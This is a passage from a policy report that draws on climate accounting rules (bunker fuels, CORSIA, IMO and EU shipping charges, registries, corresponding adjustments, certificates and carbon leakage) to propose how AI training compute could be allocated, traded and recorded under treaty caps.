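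| 5. Route of the ship | The Netherlands, Singapore or both | Voyages with many stops are hard to divide |
| 6. Route of the cargo or passengers | Germany, Indonesia or both | Nobody collects the data |
| 7. Owner of the cargo, or passengers' home country | Germany or Indonesia | Cargo can change hands at sea |
| 8. National waters and airspace | Each coastal state along the way | The high seas are left out |

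Counting by fuel sales is the simplest method because the figures already exist, but it produces some odd totals. In 1992, ship fuel sold in the Netherlands accounted for 33 million tonnes of CO2, more than four times the British figure, mainly because Rotterdam is a convenient place to refuel. The Dutch government could do little about this, because ships would refuel in another port if it taxed the fuel.

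Counting by flag would have moved much of the fleet's emissions to countries without Kyoto targets. Panama and Liberia together registered 28.5% of the world's cargo tonnage in 1995, while the largest owners were in Greece and Japan. Shipping also has a long history of opaque ownership, and companies can easily change where they register their ships (Selin, 2021).

In 1996, the advisory body dropped options 2, 7 and 8. The EU hoped for an agreement on the rest by 2005, but its own members couldn't agree. In a 2002 survey described in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options*, only three respondents ranked the options. The European Commission preferred allocating aviation emissions by fuel sales and shipping emissions by the ship's route. Spain preferred allocating emissions by the airline's nationality, and Austria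 wanted to set caps for companies instead of countries.

The Danish agency found that most countries' aviation totals were similar whether it counted emissions by fuel sales, by aircraft route or by passenger and cargo route. All three methods disadvantaged countries with large hub airports, because those countries would have to count passengers who were only changing planes. The climate convention takes decisions by consensus, so a few dissatisfied countries could block any of the methods.

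The Kyoto Protocol also conflicted in principle with shipping rules, because it gave targets only to industrialised countries, while shipping rules normally apply to every ship regardless of its flag. The Danish agency noted that three of the remaining options would assign more than a third of aviation emissions to developing countries, even though many of the passengers came from rich ones. By 2010 and 2011, according to UNFCCC, the advisory body was only noting the two agencies' reports and inviting more.

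### CORSIA: offsetting growth by route

The EU was dissatisfied with ICAO's slow progress and began charging for flight emissions itself in 2012. The charge covered emissions from the whole journey of any flight that took off or landed in Europe. The United States, China and India protested, and within a year the EU had suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. ICAO's members then agreed to develop a global scheme and adopted it in 2016 as the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA).

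CORSIA avoids the question of whose emissions they are. A flight is covered if the countries at both ends take part, whichever airline operates it. Each airline reports to one government, usually the one that licensed it. If total emissions on the covered routes exceed a baseline, every airline has to pay for a share of the excess by buying offset units, each of which represents a tonne of CO2 avoided or removed elsewhere:

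units owed = airline's covered emissions × (sector emissions − baseline) ÷ sector emissions

The baseline is 85% of 2019 emissions. Suppose airlines emitted 500 million tonnes on the covered routes in 2019, so the baseline is 425 million. If they emit 500 million again in a later year, they exceed the baseline by 75 million, and the fraction is 75 ÷ 500, or 15%, which is close to the actual figure for 2024. An airline that emits 2 million tonnes then owes 300,000 units. The same 15% applies even if its own emissions have fallen since 2019, because individual growth doesn't enter the formula until 2033.

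The scheme has three phases. Airlines owed nothing in the pilot phase, from 2021 to 2023, because the pandemic had pushed emissions below the baseline. The first phase covers 2024 to 2026, and airlines have until January 2028 to hand over the units for it. Countries could choose whether to join these two phases, and China, India, Brazil and Russia stayed out, so a flight from Paris to Beijing has been exempt. In the last phase, which starts in January 2027, participation is compulsory for countries with a significant share of air traffic, though most of the poorest countries and small islands remain exempt. ICAO has no power to punish a government that doesn't comply.

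CORSIA is also not a cap. Airlines can emit as much as they like, provided they buy the units.

### The Net-Zero Framework and the vote that didn't happen

The IMO's draft Net-Zero Framework would have regulated the greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy from a ship's fuel, including emissions from producing the fuel. It covered large ships, those above 5,000 gross tonnes, which emit about 85% of international shipping's CO2. The reference level was the 2008 average of 93.3 grams of CO2e per megajoule. In 2028, the easier of two targets would have been 4% below this level and the stricter one 17% below. By 2035, the targets would have been 30% and 43% below.

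A ship that missed a target would have bought "remedial units", at $100 a tonne for the gap between the two targets and $380 a tonne for anything above the easier one. Suppose a ship uses 100 million megajoules in 2028, from fuel exactly at the reference level:

| Part of the emissions | Grams per megajoule | Tonnes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the easier target | 3.73 | 373 | $142,000 |
| Between the two targets | 12.13 | 1,213 | $121,000 |
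| Below the stricter target | 77.44 | 7,744 | 0 |

The ship would have paid about $263,000, or $28 for each of its 9,330 tonnes. The money would have gone into an international fund, partly to help developing countries clean up their shipping. No country would have had to count the tonnes in its inventory.

The IMO's members approved the draft Net-Zero Framework in April 2025, but in October they voted 57 to 49 to postpone its adoption for a year. The IMO then reserved 4 December 2026 for the decision. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported that the IMO later gave that day to its regular environment committee, so no vote took place. Some delegations had begun to argue that the IMO's air pollution rules couldn't include compulsory payments.

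Most countries backed the core design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The United States led the opposition alongside Saudi Arabia and other oil producers, and a US official reportedly threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from countries that supported the measure, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Several large flag states also opposed the measure. The IMO's secretary-general defended the decision not to force a vote, saying governments would later have to cooperate on guidelines and certification.

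The committee instead agreed on a three-page outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the two targets with a single one that would split in two later, without giving a date or any figures. Companies that missed the target could invest in clean shipping projects and earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. A delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knows how this would work. The rules would take effect in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Members will meet in April and October 2027, and the postponed session could resume on 15 October at the earliest, according to Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*.

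### The EU's half of each voyage

The EU added shipping to its trading system in January 2024. Shipping companies must surrender allowances for all the emissions of large ships on voyages between EU ports, and for half the emissions of voyages that start or end outside the EU. The obligation covered 40% of these amounts for 2024 and 70% for 2025, and covers them in full from 2026.

For the voyage from Rotterdam to Singapore, the company would owe 1,575 allowances, which cost €126,000 at €80 each. The ship's Panamanian flag and Greek owner do not affect the bill. The EU can enforce the rule without help from either country, because it can turn away the ships of a company that repeatedly fails to pay.

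Charging for half of a voyage's emissions lets the country at the other end charge for the other half. If Singapore did so, the two charges would cover the voyage exactly once, but if Singapore charged for all of it, the company would pay for 150% of the voyage's emissions. Gao reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants an IMO measure to replace regional charges for this reason, though that may take some time. If the IMO has not adopted a global carbon price by 2028, EU law requires the Commission to consider charging for more than half.

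### Compute outside the territorial rule

A few kinds of computing could be as hard to assign to a country as a ship's fuel, though most are still small or planned.

Some training runs already cross borders. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, on chips in five countries across three continents. Training used a trillion tokens, so the architecture-based formula gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to need advance approval under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The territorial rule can still divide the operations because every chip was in some country, but no host country sees the whole run.

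Orbital computing exists only on a tiny scale. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025 and trained a very small language model on it. At 40% utilisation, that chip would need about 80 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Chinese companies and researchers have launched a dozen satellites that process data in orbit. Google intends to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and SpaceX applied in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites as data centres.

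Data centres at sea have so far been close to shore. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company runs an underwater data centre off Hainan. Each site is in its country's waters, so neither raises an accounting problem. A floating data centre on the high seas would be under the jurisdiction of its flag state, like any other ship.

Some facilities also have another state's legal protection. Estonia keeps copies of government data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials may not enter without permission. The data embassy doesn't train AI models. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft law for a much broader arrangement, in which foreign governments could apply their own laws to data centres on Saudi soil. A compute ledger should still count such a site towards the host country's total, since the chips are there, but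 the host may be unable to inspect it. A treaty could require the foreign government to admit inspectors, with the chips assumed to run at peak speed if it refuses.

### Three remedies for chips in orbit

Suppose Site 3's 25,000 chips were on satellites instead of in country Z. At about a kilowatt per chip, they would need 25 megawatts. That is more than a hundred times what the International Space Station's solar panels produce, so nobody could build this soon. In this example, Alder and Birch launch the satellites from Z, and Alder uses them for 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP of training. Each country has a cap of 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year.

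| Rule for operations in orbit | Country X | Country Y | Country Z | Separate account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.728 × 10^26 | 8.64 × 10^25 | 0 | 0 |
| State of registry, if Z registers the satellites | 1.728 × 10^26 | 8.64 × 10^25 | 8.64 × 10^25 | 0 |
| Developer's home state | 2.592 × 10^26 | 8.64 × 10^25 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate international account | 1.728 × 10^26 | 8.64 × 10^25 | 0 | 8.64 × 10^25 |

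Without a rule, a quarter of Alder's training disappears from the national totals.

Space law already has a version of the flag rule. A launching state is one that launches an object, pays for the launch or provides the territory or launch site. X, Y and Z could therefore all have a claim, but under a 1975 UN convention they must agree on one of them to register the satellite, and that state keeps jurisdiction over it. This assigns each satellite to one country, and the launch gives inspectors a last chance to count the chips. But the parties would have good reason to choose Z, which has room under its cap, over X, which would exceed its own by 30%. A country outside the treaty would suit them even better, and it could attract many registrations, as Panama and Liberia have with ships.

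Counting the operations by the developer's home state adds them to X's total and causes a breach. X's government can respond by ordering Alder's managers to stop, even if it can't reach the satellites. As on the ground, a developer can evade the rule by moving its headquarters or hiding behind a shell company. The rule should apply only where no country hosts the chips, so that no operation is counted twice.

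With a separate account, nobody would have to decide which country the orbital operations belonged to. A treaty body could cap the account at, say, 5 × 10^25 FLOP a year and sell shares of it to developers, in which case Alder would have to cut its orbital training by 42%. The shipping talks show the weakness of this idea, which is that the account is only another memo item until negotiators agree on the cap. If the cap were looser than the national ones, developers would also have a reason to move their chips into orbit.

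The developer's home state looks like the best default of the three. The state of registry should report the number and type of chips on every satellite before launch, so that X doesn't have to rely on Alder's logs alone. If orbital computing grew large, governments could replace the default with a separate account, but only once they had agreed on its cap. The same arrangement would work for a ship on the high seas, with the flag state reporting the chips on board.

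### Leaving a category out at the start

Kyoto's negotiators had some good reasons to leave out bunker fuels. The UN secretariat estimated that international aviation and shipping each caused about 2% of global emissions in 1990, and no rule for allocating these emissions to countries had wide support. Insisting on one could have prevented an agreement on most of the remaining 96%. Governments also had usable data for their own territory, whereas only seven of the industrialised countries had reported separate figures for ship fuel.

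The exclusion was hard to reverse. By 1999, the EU was telling the UN that any change would have to wait for the next round of targets, because it would mean revising the inventory guidelines that applied to the first. The EU added that including the fuels would considerably change some countries' emission levels, which negotiators would have to consider when setting new targets. The aviation and shipping agencies had little reason to hurry, since they faced no consequences if they failed to agree. Airlines first owed offsets for their emissions in 2024, 27 years after Kyoto, and shipping still has no global carbon price.

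The case for excluding orbital compute is weaker, even though its share is far smaller than 2%. Ports, airlines and flag states already had a lot to lose in 1997, but hardly anyone yet depends on training models in space, so a rule would meet less resistance now than after companies have launched thousands of satellites. If governments still couldn't agree, they could leave orbital compute out of the caps for five years, with a treaty clause that then counts it towards the developer's home state unless they have agreed on another rule. Kyoto had no such clause, so countries that didn't want a limit on bunker fuels could avoid one by prolonging the talks.

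## Preventing two parties from claiming the same reduction

An airline that buys an offset unit under CORSIA pays for an emissions cut elsewhere, such as at a foreign landfill that starts capturing its methane. The same cut will appear in the inventory of the landfill's home country. Whether this overlap matters depends on how each party uses the reduction.

The overlap can be harmless if two companies only describe the tonne in separate reports, as when companies in a supply chain report the same emissions in different scopes. It becomes a problem when the tonne counts towards two binding limits. Suppose the landfill cuts 1,000 tonnes and sells the same 1,000 credits to both a steelworks and a cement works, and each credit lets its holder emit one extra tonne. If both plants use all their credits, they emit 2,000 extra tonnes, so total emissions rise by 1,000 tonnes even though each plant's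 records look correct.

### Serial numbers and transaction logs

Under the Kyoto Protocol, each country with a target kept a registry, an electronic system of accounts for emission units. Every unit had a serial number and could be in only one account at a time. When a Dutch company sold a unit to a Spanish one, the proposed transfer went to the International Transaction Log, a central system at the UN climate secretariat. The log checked that the unit existed, that the seller held it and that nobody had already used it. When a country used a unit to meet its target, its registry moved the unit to a retirement account, and nobody could trade it again. The EU's trading system worked in much the same way, with its own transaction log.

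The EU's emissions trading system and the Kyoto Protocol had different rules for when a credit counted as used. Companies in the EU could surrender some Kyoto credits from projects in developing countries in place of EU allowances. Once a Hungarian company had surrendered a credit, it was spent under EU rules, but under Kyoto it now belonged to the Hungarian government, which had plenty of other units to meet its own target and could legally sell it. In March 2010, Hungary sold about two million of these credits. Some passed through several traders and reached a Paris exchange, where another European company could have bought and surrendered them again. Two exchanges suspended spot trading in the credits. Traders could identify the used credits by their serial numbers, and the European Commission changed the registry rules to stop surrendered credits from returning to the EU market.

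In January 2011, thieves broke into accounts in several national registries and took roughly two million allowances. The Commission halted transfers across the EU. The theft didn't raise the cap, since each stolen allowance still permitted only one tonne, but buyers no longer knew whether their allowances were legally theirs. The EU then replaced the national registries with a single one. It required a second person to approve transfers, delayed many transfers by 26 hours, and legally protected anyone who bought a stolen allowance in good faith.

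### Corresponding adjustments under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement lets countries trade reductions even though they set their own targets. It guards against double counting with a "corresponding adjustment", in which the seller adds the tonnes it has sold to its emissions balance and the buyer subtracts them. Suppose countries X and Y each have a limit of 100 million tonnes. X emits 90 million, Y emits 110 million, and X sells 10 million tonnes of reductions to Y. After the adjustment, each country has a balance of 100 million tonnes.

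| Million tonnes | X | Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual emissions | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Balance with adjustment | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Balance if only Y adjusts | 90 | 100 | 190 |

In the last row, X still seems to have room to emit another 10 million tonnes. If it did, the two countries would emit 210 million tonnes in total and both would appear to comply. The adjustment changes only the balance that countries compare with their targets, so their inventories still show 90 and 110 million tonnes.

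Around the start of 2024, Switzerland made the first purchase of this kind for its Paris target: 1,916 tonnes of reductions from electric buses in Bangkok. Thailand has to add those tonnes to its own emissions balance. Under CORSIA, a country that hosts an offset project must likewise promise to make an adjustment. It is still disputed whether an adjustment is also needed when a company buys a credit only for a voluntary claim, because the host country might count the same reduction and do less elsewhere.

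A seller's adjustment can be too small when its target covers different years from the buyer's. A country with a target only for 2030 may average its sales over the whole target period. If X sold 10 million tonnes in one year of a ten-year period, it could add only 1 million to its 2030 balance, while a buyer with yearly limits subtracted all 10 million. Countries that trade compute quotas should therefore have caps for the same years.

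### Electricity certificates

Registries also track renewable electricity certificates, but the main problem has been that a certificate can be genuine, have only one owner and still give a misleading picture of emissions. A generator receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour of renewable power and can sell it separately from the electricity. Companies report their Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid, while the market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity a company has bought by contract or certificate.

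Suppose a grid supplies 50,000 megawatt-hours from wind and 50,000 from coal, and the coal plant emits one tonne per megawatt-hour. A data centre and a steelworks each use half the power, and the data centre buys all the wind certificates.

| Method | Data centre (tonnes) | Steelworks (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Market-based, steelworks uses the residual mix | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
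| Market-based, steelworks uses the grid average | 0 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

The residual mix, the electricity left over after certificate holders have claimed their share, is all coal in this example. If the steelworks uses the grid average instead, both companies claim some of the same wind power and half the emissions go unreported. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes a proposed revision that would end this option by requiring companies without certificates to use the residual mix or, where none exists, an emission factor for fossil power.

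Even with the residual mix, the data centre can report zero without changing what the power stations burn. In a 2022 article in *Nature Climate Change*, Anders Bjørn and colleagues examined 115 companies with climate targets. The companies reported a combined 31% cut in Scope 2 emissions between 2015 and 2019, but the cut was only about 10% without the reductions claimed through certificates. The calculation assumes the certificates led to no new renewable generation. That assumption may be too harsh in some markets, though certificates have often been too cheap to pay for a new wind farm.

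Large technology companies show similar gaps. According to figures that David Patterson, a Google engineer, compiled for SIGARCH, Amazon reported emissions of 15.7 million tonnes by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based one. Certificates bought without the electricity covered 58% of Amazon's energy. Patterson favours matching each hour's consumption with clean power generated in the same hour on the same grid. On that basis, Google's 2023 emissions were 212 kilograms per megawatt-hour, compared with 135 by the market-based method and 366 by the location-based one.

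The GHG Protocol has proposed hourly matching for large organisations. Consider a data centre that uses 10 megawatts day and night and buys the output of a solar farm that generates 20 megawatts for twelve hours a day. It can claim that all its power is solar under annual matching, but only half under hourly matching, because surplus power generated during the day can't be counted against what it uses at night.

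Of the 909 respondents who rated this proposal, 22% supported it and 70% gave it low or no support, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026). Among companies, 82% gave it low or no support. Opponents mainly feared that it would discourage companies from buying clean energy and would be expensive to administer. Some supporters of stricter rules objected that the proposal doesn't require the power to come from new projects, so a company could match every hour with power from a dam built decades ago. The results mostly reflect companies' concerns about cost, since companies made up almost half the respondents and would have to do the matching. In July 2026, the standards board asked its working group to develop several reporting approaches instead of settling on one.

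Compute allowances should therefore never reduce the number of operations a developer reports. If Alder performs 3.456 × 10^26 FLOP and buys extra allowances, it should still report 3.456 × 10^26 FLOP, and only its limit should rise.

### Proposals for tradable compute permits

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits for high-stakes training runs, with a regulator capping the compute available for these runs in each period. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits per operation. This would reward safety work, but the number of permits would no longer fix the amount of compute. If every developer's safeguards halved the permits it needed, permits for 10^27 FLOP would allow 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Christoph relies on random audits and rising penalties for enforcement, and doesn't propose a registry.

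The scheme by Bornstein and Bedi has a looser cap. Its benchmarking formula multiplies a company's own FLOP by an approved amount of power per FLOP, so a company that doubles its output can receive twice as many allowances. Their proof that trading reduces compute also assumes a fixed allowance price and doesn't require purchases to equal sales. With their cost and price parameters both set at 0.01 and k at 1, two identical companies with allowances for 5 units of compute would each want to use 7.07 units and buy the missing 2.07, although neither has any to sell. In a real market, the price would rise until purchases equaled sales. A registry would enforce that balance by refusing to credit a buyer without debiting a seller.

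Other proposals track hardware. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) discusses Plan A, a proposal for governments to auction tradable permits to build compute. Such a permit limits capacity but not how much it is used. With a permit for 25,000 of Alder's chips, a developer could perform 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days or 3.15 × 10^26 in a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry that must be updated with the new owner and location whenever a chip is sold, and estimates that governments could set it up in less than a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that inspectors compare a similar registry with factory output, customs papers and cloud companies' purchases. These registries could prevent two owners from registering the same chip, but they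 wouldn't show whether two developers had used the same allowance.

### A trade, a loan and a missing cluster

If one allowance permits 10^22 FLOP, Alder and Birch each receive 30,000 allowances under each company's cap of 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, used earlier. Alder's three-site run needs 34,560, so it buys 4,560 from Birch, whose balance falls to 25,440. If Birch's balance stayed at 30,000 after the sale, the two companies could lawfully perform 6.456 × 10^26 FLOP under a combined cap of 6 × 10^26.

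Trading allowances suits a cap on total compute, but it would defeat a cap meant to stop any one developer from becoming too powerful, because the richest developer could buy everyone else's allowances. Allowances also should not let a developer exceed a separate limit on single runs.

Countries could trade in the same way. If X bought 3 × 10^25 FLOP from Y, X's national cap would rise from 2 × 10^26 to 2.3 × 10^26 and Y's would fall to 1.7 × 10^26.

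Saving allowances for later is riskier for compute than for carbon, because one large run can produce a more capable model than several smaller ones. A developer that used half its allowances for two years could save 30,000 and then train with 6 × 10^26 FLOP in the third year. Training allowances should therefore expire at the end of the year. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme needs this rule less because it covers only inference.

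Loans between affiliates can also create double claims. Suppose Alder's subsidiary Cedar has its own account with 4,000 allowances. It uses 3,000 and lends the other 1,000 to Alder, which surrenders them. If Cedar still lists them as unused, it can sell them to another developer, so 10^25 FLOP of quota covers 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training. The registry should treat a loan as a transfer, so that Cedar's balance falls at once and Alder must repay the loan with different allowances. If the law gives the group a single account, a loan within the group doesn't change that account's balance.

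A registry of allowances cannot detect compute that nobody reports. If Alder and Birch follow different boundary rules and both leave out Site 2, 8,640 allowances stay unused and either company could sell its spare ones. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore wants auditors to look for hidden compute as well as check how companies use the compute they disclose. The provider's bills would help, because cloud companies charge for chips by the hour and so can work out a customer's total FLOP (*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, 2023). Birch's bills would show 60 million chip-hours at Site 2, but Birch would also need to know the utilisation to convert these into operations.

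### What an allowance record should contain

The record has to connect each allowance to the work it covers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes logs that could supply much of this information. For each research job, a company would record the owner, chip type, time window, chip-hours, code and datasets, and link the job to any other jobs it started. These links would help an auditor group the parts of a run that a developer had spread over several sites.

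The table shows a possible record for the 4,560 allowances that Alder bought from Birch, if Alder uses them for part of its training at Site 2.

| Field | Example | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | 25,441 to 30,000 | Copies of the same allowance |
| Unit and counting rule | 10^22 FLOP each, all precisions equal | Companies counting differently |
| Issuer and year | Treaty authority, year 1 | Use in a later year |
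| Holder and parent company | Alder, no parent | Two holders, or a hidden affiliate |
| Transfers | Sold by Birch, approved by two people at each company | Theft, or a lender keeping what it lent |
| Status | Surrendered, with the date | A second use |
| Change to national caps | None | Two countries using the same quota |
| Training run and site | Alder's run, Site 2 | One allowance covering two runs |
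| Chips and time | 31.7 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation | Too few allowances for the work |
| Provider's entry | Birch's bill to Alder for the same hours | A cluster that both companies leave out |

If permits are risk-weighted, as Christoph proposes, the record must also include the weight and the unweighted number of operations. Every scheme that accepts the allowance should use the same status field. Otherwise, a national regulator could mark an allowance as spent while a treaty body still listed it as available, and a government could resell it as Hungary resold its credits.

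The authority could publish only each company's balance and the serial numbers of surrendered allowances, because the names of training runs and the hours they took could reveal a developer's plans. A buyer could then check that an allowance was unused without learning what anyone had trained.

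## Leakage: activity that moves outside the rules

A registry can stop two companies from using the same allowance, but it tracks only the activity that the law covers. If a limit in Europe leads steel buyers to order from works elsewhere, European emissions fall and foreign ones rise. Economists express this leakage as a rate:

leakage rate = rise in emissions outside ÷ cut in emissions inside

Suppose a rule leads EU steelworks to make 1 million tonnes less steel. At 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, their emissions fall by 2 million tonnes. Foreign works, which emit 2.5 tonnes per tonne of steel, make 200,000 tonnes more and add 500,000 tonnes of CO2, so the leakage rate is 25%. If they replaced all the lost steel, the rate would be 125% and the rule would have raised global emissions. Leakage includes only the increase caused by the rule, so researchers have to estimate what foreign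 works would have emitted without it.

Leakage can happen when a company closes a plant at home and expands one abroad, or when foreign rivals win its customers without any plant moving. When regulated countries burn less coal and gas, world prices fall and other countries burn more. A supplier can also send its cleanest output to the regulated market and its dirtiest to other markets. Leakage can be negative, for instance if a company develops a cleaner process for its European plants and then uses it everywhere.

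### Forecasts and measurements

Models of whole economies typically forecast leakage of 5% to 25%, though some forecast higher rates for steel and cement, according to *Carbon leakage and competitiveness*. Forecasts for the Kyoto targets ranged from below zero to 100%, as Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) note in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*. The results depend heavily on assumptions, such as how readily buyers switch to foreign steel.

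Dechezleprêtre and colleagues looked for leakage in company records from 2007 to 2014. They compared 261 multinationals that had plants in the EU's trading system with 861 that didn't, and calculated Europe's share of each company's worldwide emissions. If a company emits 60 tonnes in Europe and 40 elsewhere, moving 6 tonnes abroad lowers the European share from 60% to 54%. The researchers found no such shift in the regulated companies compared with the others, and could rule out a leakage rate above 14%. Regulated companies also cut their emissions outside Europe. But the researchers tracked emissions within each company, so they would have missed leakage from sales lost to foreign rivals.

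Trade data can pick up those lost sales. *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues, 2024) combined such data with satellite-based estimates of emissions from steel and cement plants in 140 countries. Leakage offset 13% of domestic cuts on average, because countries imported more, though not from dirtier producers. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) covered 14 manufacturing industries in 49 countries and found a median leakage rate of about 3% but an average of 14%. Leakage was low in most industries but much higher in basic metals and in small open economies. In this sample, carbon taxes and trading systems increased imports and also made them dirtier.

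Some studies of the EU system do find leakage. Böning, Di Nino and Folger, in *Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU, a lesson learned*, conclude that the system cut EU emissions by 2 to 2.5 percentage points a year but that some of the emissions moved abroad. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also cite a study that found Italian companies increased production in their foreign subsidiaries, especially in industries that trade a lot.

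Low carbon prices probably explain much of why leakage has been small. The average steel or cement plant in the study by Teusch and colleagues faced a price of $1.40 per tonne at the start of 2015 and $10.90 at the end of 2021. The industries most likely to move also received most of their EU allowances for free. The measurements therefore can't show how much production would leave at €80 a tonne without free allowances.

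### What free allowances cost

Suppose a steelworks makes 1 million tonnes of steel and emits 1.8 million tonnes of CO2. If the benchmarking formula uses an approved rate of 1.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, with no further adjustment, the steelworks receives 1.5 million free allowances. It buys the other 300,000 at €80 each, for €24 million, instead of paying €144 million for all 1.8 million.

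If the works later moves production abroad, it loses the free allowances for that production, so it saves only €24 per tonne of steel in carbon costs instead of €144. It still has good reason to cut emissions, because emitting 0.1 tonnes less per tonne of steel saves it €8 million a year. *The Economics of Carbon Leakage Mitigation Policies* (Ambec, Esposito and Pacelli, 2024) reaches the same result with a trade model, but there free allowances also draw more carbon-intensive producers into the market.

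In this example, the government gives up €120 million a year that it could have used to lower other taxes. Steel buyers also pay little of the carbon cost, so they have less reason to use other materials. According to *Carbon leakage and competitiveness*, fear of leakage also weakened the EU's overall cap.

### The EU's border charge

The EU is replacing free allowances with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). It covers iron and steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers must buy a certificate for each tonne of emissions from making the goods (embedded emissions), with a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad. From October 2023 to the end of 2025, they only had to report these emissions. Imports since January 2026 incur the charge, but certificate sales don't start until 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission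 outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*).

The European Commission's *First CBAM certificate price is now available* (2026) explains that each quarter's certificate price follows the average at EU allowance auctions. Stone's *CBAM* (2026) reported a price of €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026. The charge starts low because EU producers still get most of their free allowances, and importers receive a matching deduction. Suppose a tonne of imported steel has 2 tonnes of embedded emissions and the benchmark is 1.5. In 2026, the importer deducts 97.5% of the benchmark and pays for 0.54 tonnes, or about €41. Once the deduction ends in 2034, the importer would pay €151 for the same steel at that certificate price.

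Early figures mainly show that the customs system works. By 7 January 2026, more than 12,000 importers had applied for authorisation and more than 4,100 had received it, according to The Brussels Times' *Tougher EU customs checks as carbon border rules enforce 50-tonne limits*. Importers declared 1.66 million tonnes of covered goods in the first six days. EUROMETAL's *Iron, steel dominate first CBAM imports* reports that iron and steel made up 98% of this. Dolphin and Ferrucci (2026), in *The EU's CBAM*, estimate that the charge adds only 0.1% to the total value of EU imports, though the effect on some metal products could be large.

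The charge protects EU steelmakers from cheaper imports at home, but not when they export and compete with foreign works that may pay no carbon price. It also gives manufacturers a reason to make steel goods abroad, since many finished products are exempt. On 1 December 2026, EU negotiators agreed to add 417 categories of such products from 2028. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) gives the criteria: carbon must account for at least 5% of a product's cost, imports for at least 10% of its EU market, and its production for at least 150,000 tonnes of CO2. The annual value of covered imports would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion. The Council and Parliament still have to adopt the deal, which also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances", according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions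 border levy* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that trade has begun to change. In *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India*, Vriz, Taschini and colleagues (2026) found that Indian steelmakers with high emissions cut their exports to the EU during the reporting phase, while those with low emissions kept theirs steady. The researchers consider this consistent with the EU's aims. But if the dirtier companies simply sold the same steel elsewhere, global emissions didn't fall.

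### Resource shuffling in California

California has dealt with this problem since 2013. Its carbon market covers imported electricity as well as power plants in the state, because California buys roughly a quarter of its power from elsewhere. An importer surrenders allowances according to the emissions of the plant specified in its contract. If the contract doesn't specify a plant, the state assumes 0.428 tonnes of CO2e per megawatt-hour, about what a gas plant emits.

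Suppose a utility in a neighbouring state owns a dam and a coal plant that emits one tonne per megawatt-hour. Each supplies 1 million megawatt-hours a year. California used to buy the coal power, and the utility's local customers used the hydropower.

| Contract | California counts (tonnes) | Actual emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| California buys the coal power | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| California buys the hydropower, local customers get the coal power | 0 | 1,000,000 |
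| California buys the coal power without a named source | 428,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the second row, California reports a cut of a million tonnes, although both plants run exactly as before. This is called resource shuffling, and its leakage rate is 100%.

California forbids resource shuffling but allows many transactions that resemble it. In 2013, for example, Southern California Edison sold its 48% share of two coal units in New Mexico to an Arizona utility, and the units kept running. Another state law had already restricted the company's investment in coal, so the carbon market wasn't the only reason for the sale. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review, reports that after-the-fact studies have found leakage through electricity trade between US states.

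Steelmakers can shuffle too. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, estimates that Chinese exporters' goods would incur €1,385 million a year in border charges by 2034 if they had average Chinese emissions, but only €303 million if China sent its cleanest products to the EU. That would be fairly easy because the covered exports make up 0.8% of China's flat steel production. Indian suppliers have the same option, according to Argus Media's *Indian steel's CBAM hit softer than expected* (2026). Shuffling is easiest when the regulated market is small compared with the clean supply elsewhere.

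### How easily training can move

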